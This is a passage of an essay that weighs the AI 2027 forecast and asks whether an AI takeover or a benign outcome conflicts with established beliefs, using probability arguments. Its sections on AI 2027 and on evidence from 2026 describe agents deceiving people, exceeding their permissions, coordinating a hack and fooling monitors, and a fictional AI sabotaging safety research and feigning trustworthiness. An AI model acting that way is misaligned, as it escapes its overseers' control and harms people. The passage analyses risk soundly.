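The team graded the scenario again in August, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 per cent. We can't treat the whole increase as a sign of faster progress, because the team also changed the method. Among other changes, they removed the old predictions for mid-2025 benchmark scores, including SWE-bench, which had been far behind schedule.

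Lifland and colleagues also reported some clear misses. In the story, China brings its AI companies together in a single national project in mid-2026. Lifland and colleagues say they would probably have heard if this had happened. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, though they wonder whether they chose a poor survey to measure it.

### How far to trust the grades

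The people who made the predictions also decided which ones to score, how to weight them, and in some cases what had actually happened. For example, nobody can directly observe how much AI speeds up AI research, so they compared their old estimate with their new one. A member of the team explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this prediction scored low mostly because they had changed their minds about the size of the speed-up, not about how fast it was growing. One reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo asked how they could grade the leading company's lead without naming the company.

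There are also some reasons to trust them. They published their estimates in a spreadsheet, reported their misses, and in February put the lower average in the headline when they could have argued for the higher one. But independent graders using rules set in advance would be more convincing, especially for the predictions without numbers.

Kokotajlo's supporters also point to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he "got it all right", then lists exceptions. The scenario had the USA restricting exports of computer chips to China in 2024 and AI beating humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The rise in AI propaganda that it predicted did not happen. The record is still impressive for such a detailed forecast, but it is only one forecast, and people might have forgotten it if it had failed. The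 praise also comes from Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*.

### What early success shows about the endings

*AI 2027* has one storyline until October 2027, when it splits into the race and slowdown endings. Its authors have so far graded only predictions about events before the split. The story's predictions for 2025 and 2026 are equally likely to come true under either ending, so if they do, the likelihood ratio between the endings is 1.

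Early success can still make both endings more probable relative to a future in which AI progress stalls. Suppose, using invented figures, that we start with a 10 per cent chance of a takeover, a 10 per cent chance that people build superintelligence and keep control of it, and an 80 per cent chance that nobody builds it in the period we care about. Suppose the early predictions were also twice as likely to succeed if superintelligence was coming as if it was not. After they succeed, the probabilities are about 17, 17 and 67 per cent. Takeover and the good outcome are both more probable than before, and they remain equally probable.

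Even the support for superintelligence may be modest. The AI Futures Project warned in the original text that its forecast up to 2026 relied heavily on extending existing trends, and that its later predictions were much less certain because they depended on AI speeding up its own development. Someone can expect the trends to continue for another year without expecting that acceleration. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly points out that people may agree about future benchmark scores but disagree about how much those scores matter, citing Lifland and the company Mechanize as an example.

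The predictions most useful for telling the endings apart concern AI systems' goals, and are much harder to grade than predictions about revenue or test scores. A reader commenting on Lifland and Kokotajlo objected that we can't grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong. In the race ending, the AI systems appear trustworthy until they no longer need people's cooperation, so a long period without trouble would not rule it out. The story does predict earlier warning signs, such as evidence that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. But researchers find these signs before the committee votes, so even if we found clear evidence of this kind, we would not know which ending to expect.

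## What AI takeover and benign scenarios conflict with

The early predictions in *AI 2027* favour neither of its endings, so we have to examine the two general claims directly. For each claim, we can ask which well-supported belief we would have to give up if it were true, as we did with the lottery ticket that nobody bought.

### What each claim needs

Every takeover scenario requires AI systems that can overpower people, that pursue aims their developers did not intend, and that people fail to stop in time. The outcome could be benign if developers build extremely capable AI and either keep it under control or give it good aims that last as it becomes more capable. It could also be benign if AI improves and spreads slowly enough for governments, courts and companies to adapt.

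A benign outcome requires more than avoiding an AI takeover. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list takeover as one of several "grand challenges" that a rapid acceleration of AI would bring. Others include highly destructive technologies and new ways to concentrate power or lock in particular values.

Two people can also agree on the probability of a takeover for opposite reasons. Suppose Ana and Ben both think a takeover is impossible without superintelligence.

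| | Chance of superintelligence this century | Chance of takeover if it arrives | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Ben | 80% | 5% | 4% |

If Ana and Ben learned that superintelligence was certain to arrive, Ana would raise her estimate of the probability of a takeover to 80 per cent, while Ben would raise his only to 5 per cent. A takeover conflicts with Ana's beliefs about the pace of progress and with Ben's beliefs about developers' control over their systems. Critics of the takeover claim usually have one of these beliefs in mind, and the evidence for one may be much better than for the other.

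### Slow diffusion and the lack of a precedent

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. According to a course summary from Aalborg University, they expect AI to have its effects gradually, over decades, and think existing institutions are sufficient to keep people in control. According to Jotwell, a review site for legal scholars, they call AI "normal" in contrast to the extraordinary claims of the strongest believers in *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

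Kapoor and Narayanan also reject the hopeful version of those claims. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they contrast their view with "both utopian and dystopian visions", which they think tend to treat AI as something like a separate species. If they are right, Altman's superintelligence is as doubtful as Agent-4. In June 2026, they still described AI as transformative but normal in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*.

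The argument in *AI as Normal Technology* relies on how long new technologies take to spread. In slides for the paper, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, the products people build with it, and the spread of those products. For example, language models are an invention, and an AI code editor is a product. Some individuals then start making simple apps with such editors, and people adapt what they do to the new possibilities only later. He also stresses the big gap between models and products, because we can't tell from tests of a model whether a product is useful.

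An AI system running in its developer's own data centre could cause trouble before hospitals and airlines adopt it. A takeover within a few years therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the well-supported belief that powerful technologies take decades to change how a society works, because that belief is about technologies that people have to buy, learn and fit into their work. Slow adoption would limit how much of the economy such a system could control at first, which matters a good deal, but it would not make the system less capable.

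Adoption could also speed up. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish notes that the USA and China in *AI 2027* set up special economic zones without some of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow AI down. Profit and rivalry would give real governments a motive to do the same. This is a reason to be less sure that adoption will be slow, though the zones are only a detail of the story.

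oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. This seems right. Electricity took decades to spread, but it never had aims, so its history can't tell us much about what happens when a technology does.

No AI takeover has happened before, so it is again hard to decide which past cases to compare it with. Suppose we count 1,000 major inventions, none of which took control from people. The rule of succession, which gave Campbell's ferry a 1 in 2,002 chance of sinking, gives the next invention a 1 in 1,002 chance of taking control. But if we count only machines that are better than people at every intellectual task, there are no past cases, and the same rule gives a chance of one in two. Neither figure deserves much trust. Our experience strongly supports the belief that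 machines less capable than people don't take control from them. A takeover by superintelligence would not contradict that belief, just as ice did not contradict the belief that water is liquid in hot countries.

### Whether superintelligence is an extraordinary claim

Some critics think the conflict comes earlier, with the claim that anyone will soon build superintelligence. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, argues that we can't be confident it is more than a decade away. He thinks even a 1 per cent chance that a technology we can't be confident of surviving will arrive within a decade justifies precautions. In the comments on his post, a critic replies that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the prior probability for each one is far below 1 per cent. The critic adds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

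If we spread the probability of superintelligence arriving evenly over 1,000 decades, each decade gets 0.1 per cent. That is low only because there are so many alternatives, as with a lottery ticket's chance of winning. A prediction that superintelligence will arrive in the 2030s is therefore specific but not extraordinary.

Decades also differ in ways that lottery tickets do not. Chappell answers that superintelligence is disproportionately likely to arrive in a decade that has already seen surprising progress in AI and in which a fair number of experts think it could come soon. The critic responds by citing Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She warned of a tendency "to overrate what we find to be already interesting or remarkable". The field seemed to be moving fast, but another century passed before anyone built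 ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer.

Chappell accepts that people in 1843 should have been about 99 per cent sure of hitting an obstacle. His argument depends on the remaining 1 per cent chance, so one false start doesn't refute him. The critic's more serious objection is that language models are the wrong kind of technology because they can't assess their own weaknesses and efficiently learn what they lack. If that were well supported, superintelligence built from language models would conflict with it in any decade.

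Another critic in the discussion says that the leading thinker on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, has confidently made wrong predictions about when AGI would arrive and about imminent dangers from advanced technology. More generally, people have often predicted the end of the world, and every such prediction has failed.

If a prediction that everyone will die came true, nobody would be left to record it. The unbroken record of failed predictions is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about how likely such a disaster is. But it does show how readily people predict disaster when none is coming. Someone's prediction of disaster is therefore weak evidence by itself, and we have to rely on the person's arguments.

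A record of failed predictions about dates is easier to use, because people survive to check it. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), considers the complaint that human-level AI has always been just around the corner. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he then co-led, had studied the history and concluded that expectations peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that a second wave of excitement in the 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. On this account, researchers made one large mistake about human-level AI, rather than a long series of identical ones, and mostly learned from it. That mistake still justifies some caution about present forecasts.

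### The case against confident safety

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who expect to be safe are the ones making the extraordinary claim. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reply to readers who hope that a superintelligent AI might spare some of us that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". They add that they did not mean the book's title to express complete certainty, and compare it to warning a friend who is about to drink poison.

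Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that such an AI would not need to hate people. If it did not care about us at all and used the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". On this view, if people built superintelligence by present methods and nothing went wrong, we would have to give up at least one of two beliefs: that developers can't yet reliably choose their systems' aims, and that a much more capable side gets its way when two sides want incompatible things.

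Both beliefs have some support, but neither has enough to justify the word "overwhelmingly". Narayanan and Kapoor's work gives us reason to ask how quickly capability turns into power over factories, armies and electricity grids. Developers could also have imperfect control over an AI's aims and still produce aims compatible with human survival. A careless employee may do many things the employer never intended without wanting to destroy the company.

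The conjunction rule also applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. If each of the three requirements for a takeover has a 90 per cent chance of being met if the earlier ones are met, the probability of a takeover is 73 per cent, which is terrifying but not overwhelming. For a takeover to be 95 per cent likely, each requirement would need a probability of about 98 per cent.

Someone who gives each of the three requirements a probability of about 22 per cent will put the chance of a takeover at about 1 per cent, without being certain about anything. But if we suppose that developers do build AI capable of overpowering people, only two requirements remain, and each would need a probability of about 10 per cent to keep the total at 1 per cent. The claim that a takeover is unlikely even if superintelligence is built therefore needs considerably better support than the claim that a takeover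 is unlikely overall.

We also have to consider the hope that institutions will adapt. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the philosopher William MacAskill asked listeners to imagine that all the technological progress from 1925 to 2025 had happened in ten years. Three months would have passed between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day. People would still have thought, argued and voted at their usual speed.

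MacAskill and Narayanan both start from the well-supported belief that institutions change slowly. If institutions decide when to adopt AI, their slowness delays its effects and gives people time to prepare. But if AI research can speed up without waiting for them, their slowness leaves people unprepared. The belief is compatible with both safety and takeover, and which one it favors depends on how much AI can do before institutions allow it.

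A deliberate slowdown would help, but it conflicts with what we know about competition between companies and between countries. In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes that without a coordinated global slowdown, commercial and geopolitical rivalries are "drowning out" the dangers to the species. Clark's company is one of the competitors, which gives him an interest in the matter but also makes him well placed to describe it. Anyone who expects an agreement like the one in *AI 2040: Plan A* has to explain why the rivals would hold back this time. Governments have sometimes agreed to limit dangerous weapons, so such an agreement would be surprising but not unprecedented.

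### Claims that conflict with nothing

Other writers think that neither claim conflicts with well-supported beliefs. One commenter on Chappell's post argues that AGI in the near future would not violate known laws of physics, whereas extrasensory perception and crystal healing plausibly would. The commenter supposes a 25 per cent chance of AGI within a hundred years, or 2.5 per cent per decade if divided evenly. Dividing by five to be cautious about the next decade leaves 0.5 per cent, which the commenter still considers worth worrying about.

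This is a good answer to anyone who puts AGI in the same category as crystal healing. But a claim can be consistent with every law of physics and still be improbable, as Fred's genetic condition was. The commenter's 25 per cent is also a guess, which the commenter admits may be far too high.

Karnofsky tries to replace such guesses with something firmer. He suggests that when a claim seems "too wild", there is usually a simple way of looking at it that makes it improbable. For instance, someone who says "my startup is going to be the next Google" is talking about one of a very large number of startups. Karnofsky looks for a similar starting point for AI that could automate scientific research.

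One of the studies Karnofsky uses bases its estimates on little more than how long people had been trying to build AGI, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not yet succeeded. The table compares its best guesses for AGI with the probabilities he gave in 2021 for his research-automating AI, which AGI would include.

| By | Best guess from past effort alone | Karnofsky's estimate |
|---|---|---|
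| 2036 | 8% | more than 10% |
| 2060 | 13% | about 50% |
| 2100 | 20% | about 67% |

Moving from 13 to 50 per cent, or from 20 to 67 per cent, requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 7 or 8. If those starting points are reasonable, no extraordinary evidence is necessary. The starting points are low mainly because people had failed so far, and they had been trying only since the 1950s.

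Economic growth gives a less favourable starting point. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and Karnofsky thinks AI that automated research might raise this to 100 per cent or more. That would conflict with a long and well-documented trend, which he says makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. But he argues that growth mostly accelerated over the longer run of history. One extrapolation of that acceleration leads to explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, though he warns against relying on it. Both takeover and the more ambitious benign scenarios conflict with the two-century trend, since the decades of medical progress in a few years that Amodei describes would also break it.

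Karnofsky concludes that no expert consensus supports or contradicts his claims, because no field of experts had studied the questions. Nielsen (2023) had a similar difficulty when trying to decide what he thought about the risk of extinction from superintelligence. He expected to need a few weeks, but spent several months reading and talking to people. He then presented his observations as an imaginary interview, because he thought an ordinary essay would imply more confidence than most discussions of the subject warrant.

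If we have this little background knowledge, near-certainty in either direction is hard to justify, and a wide range of estimates is reasonable. That doesn't make the probability of a takeover 50 per cent, just as someone who has never heard of a particular horse should not give it an even chance of winning the Grand National. It is also reasonable to change an estimate a good deal when new evidence arrives, because the original was based on so little.

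### Evidence from 2026

Recent evidence is easier to weigh if we ask which requirement for a takeover it affects. The most direct evidence about AI systems' aims comes from the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. According to the report, AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions when faced with hard tasks, in order to finish the task or seem to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

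METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) is about OpenAI agents that went outside their authorised scope and coordinated a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

These findings should worry Ben more than Ana. He thinks a takeover is unlikely because developers can control what they build, and METR's findings count against that. But they don't show that the agents had the kind of aims a takeover requires. An agent trying only to get a high test score and one seeking lasting power might both break into the same computer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to find out what "motives" lay behind the most serious incidents and how those motives arose. Until someone does, we can say that agents have pursued aims their developers did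 not intend, but not how dangerous those aims would be in a more capable system.

It is also unclear how much the absence of known attempts to gain power should reassure us. Suppose we start with a 10 per cent probability of an AI takeover. If a takeover were coming, the chance of seeing no such attempts by June 2026 might still be 80 per cent, because present systems could be too weak to benefit from trying. If no takeover were coming, the chance might be 95 per cent. Seeing no attempts would then lower the probability of a takeover to about 8.6 per cent. Someone who expected dangerous systems to reveal themselves early, and so used 40 per cent instead of 80, would lower it to about 4.5 per cent.

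METR's June findings are mixed on whether people could stop a takeover. The most advanced models reasoned in ordinary language on hard tasks, so people who read that reasoning had a good chance of noticing harmful plans. Companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. This is fairly good evidence that people can catch harmful behaviour in present systems, but much weaker evidence about systems that are more capable than their monitors.

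A November 2026 post from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes models that keep improving on a task when they use far more computing power than they ever used per task in training. The post warns that this speeds up progress and makes models harder to evaluate. A test that gives a model little computing power may underestimate what it can do with much more. Narayanan warns of the opposite problem, that a model can score well on tests and still make a poor product. Both could be true of the same model, so we can't tell from test scores alone how close we are to a system that could overpower people.

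### Whether this century is a winning ticket

MacAskill once raised a more general objection, based on when we live rather than on how AI works. The philosopher Derek Parfit had claimed that "we live during the hinge of history". In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) interprets this as the claim that we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He defines a person's influence as the expected good they can do by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing it for later.

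He sets the prior probability as if we were a random sample of everyone who will ever live. If people settled just 0.1 per cent of the stars in our galaxy, there could be a trillion trillion people to come. The probability that we are among the million most influential would be

10⁶ ÷ 10²⁴ = 1 in a million trillion

With only a hundred trillion people, it would be one in 100 million, which MacAskill compares to winning a lottery.

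MacAskill knows that a low prior isn't enough to make a claim incredible. If someone shuffles a pack of cards and deals them face up, we should believe the order we see, even though its probability was about one in 10⁶⁸. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we should suspect that nobody shuffled them. He calls such a result "fishy", an idea he takes from Horwich's account of surprise.

MacAskill finds it suspicious that we seem to live at the hinge of history, because people could easily come to believe this through bad reasoning. We appreciate present events more easily than those in the distant past or future, and people who want more action against extinction have a motive to exaggerate the danger. As early as the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to seize "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

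This makes the claim more like a ticket-holder's announcement of a win than a newspaper's report of the winning number. It would be like the newspaper's report if it came from someone who could survey all of history and would have named a different century if another had been more important. Nobody can do that. Each generation can only ask about its own century, and if it is mistaken, its mistake is to think that century is the most important.

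Suppose that a hundred trillion people will ever live, and that one in 1,000 of them wrongly concludes that they are among the million most important. Then 100 billion people will make this mistake. Even if all of the million most important people recognise their own importance, someone who reaches the same conclusion has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right.

A ticket-holder can support the claim by showing the ticket, though, and we have some such evidence. MacAskill himself gives the example of economic growth. If the world economy grew by just 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth as fast as ours can therefore last only briefly in any very long history. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls within such a period, the 10,000 years around us have at least that chance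 of containing it. Dividing the 10 per cent evenly among those 100 centuries gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance.

Karnofsky also gets about 1 in 1,000, by asking when people are likely to found a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy. He put the probability that this is the most important century, in one sense or another, at 15 to 30 per cent. Reaching that from a prior of 1 in 1,000 requires a likelihood ratio of about 180 to 430. MacAskill started from 1 in 100 million, so he needed a ratio of about 10 million to reach just 10 per cent, and he doubted that informal arguments about AI could provide it. Most of their disagreement is therefore about the prior they set before considering AI in any detail.

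Toby Ord, another philosopher, proposed a prior that makes earlier people more likely to be the most influential. MacAskill objects that the results depend heavily on the reference class, and that the same method would have predicted that the most influential people lived long ago. He also asks why we should treat "most influential" differently from "funniest" or "most beautiful". One reason is that early people can affect everyone who comes after them, whereas an early comedian has no advantage over later ones. MacAskill accepts that there are reasons to expect earlier people to have more influence, but thinks we should count them as evidence rather than build them into the prior.

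### Replies to MacAskill

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, points out that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes humanity will survive, whereas Parfit thought this period was decisive because humanity might not. If we knew MacAskill's version was true, we would know that extinction wasn't going to happen this century, so preventing it would not be urgent.

Mogensen suggests saying instead that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. The low prior then disappears, because we have to average the chance of being among the most influential over the possible population sizes, rather than divide by the average population. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a lottery has ten tickets or ten million. The average number of tickets is about five million, but a given ticket's chance of winning is just over 5 per cent, almost all of it from the case where the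 lottery is small.

Similarly, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. The probability of being among the million most influential people from now on is then at least

10% × 1 million ÷ 7.7 billion = about 1 in 77,000

This is still low, but it is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion. Because the 10 per cent is only a supposition, Mogensen has not shown that extinction is likely, only that we can't use MacAskill's tiny prior as evidence against it.

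MacAskill also argued that people have become more influential over time as their knowledge has grown, so future people will probably have more influence than we do. A well-educated European in 1600, for example, believed in werewolves and could have done little about the long-run future. Mogensen replies that this argument depends on an unclear line between spending resources and investing them. The argument also has little to do with whether a takeover will happen, since AI systems could take control before our descendants can use any greater wisdom they might have had.

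Insofar as MacAskill's prior counts against a decisive AI transition, it counts equally against good and bad ones. If developers are about to create superintelligence, the people who give it good aims will be extraordinarily influential, and so will the people who fail to. His argument therefore favours futures in which nobody builds superintelligence soon, such as the one Narayanan and Kapoor expect. It does not support someone who expects superintelligence soon and is confident it will be safe.

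MacAskill has since changed his mind about how soon AI might transform the world. He told 80,000 Hours that since 2017 he had informally compared forecasts based on broad historical patterns with forecasts based on how particular things work. He found that the second kind did better on the coronavirus pandemic, solar power and AI progress. He wished he had kept a more formal record, and without one it is hard to know how many failures he has forgotten. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, did not share many of his new views.

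He gave another reason that doesn't depend on anyone's record. Investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. If progress depends on investment, AGI is more likely to arrive during this growth than in most other periods. We can check the growth without deciding how important our own century is, so this argument is less open to MacAskill's worry about flattering ourselves. Like the early success of *AI 2027*, the growth makes both takeover and a good outcome with superintelligence more probable, without favouring either.
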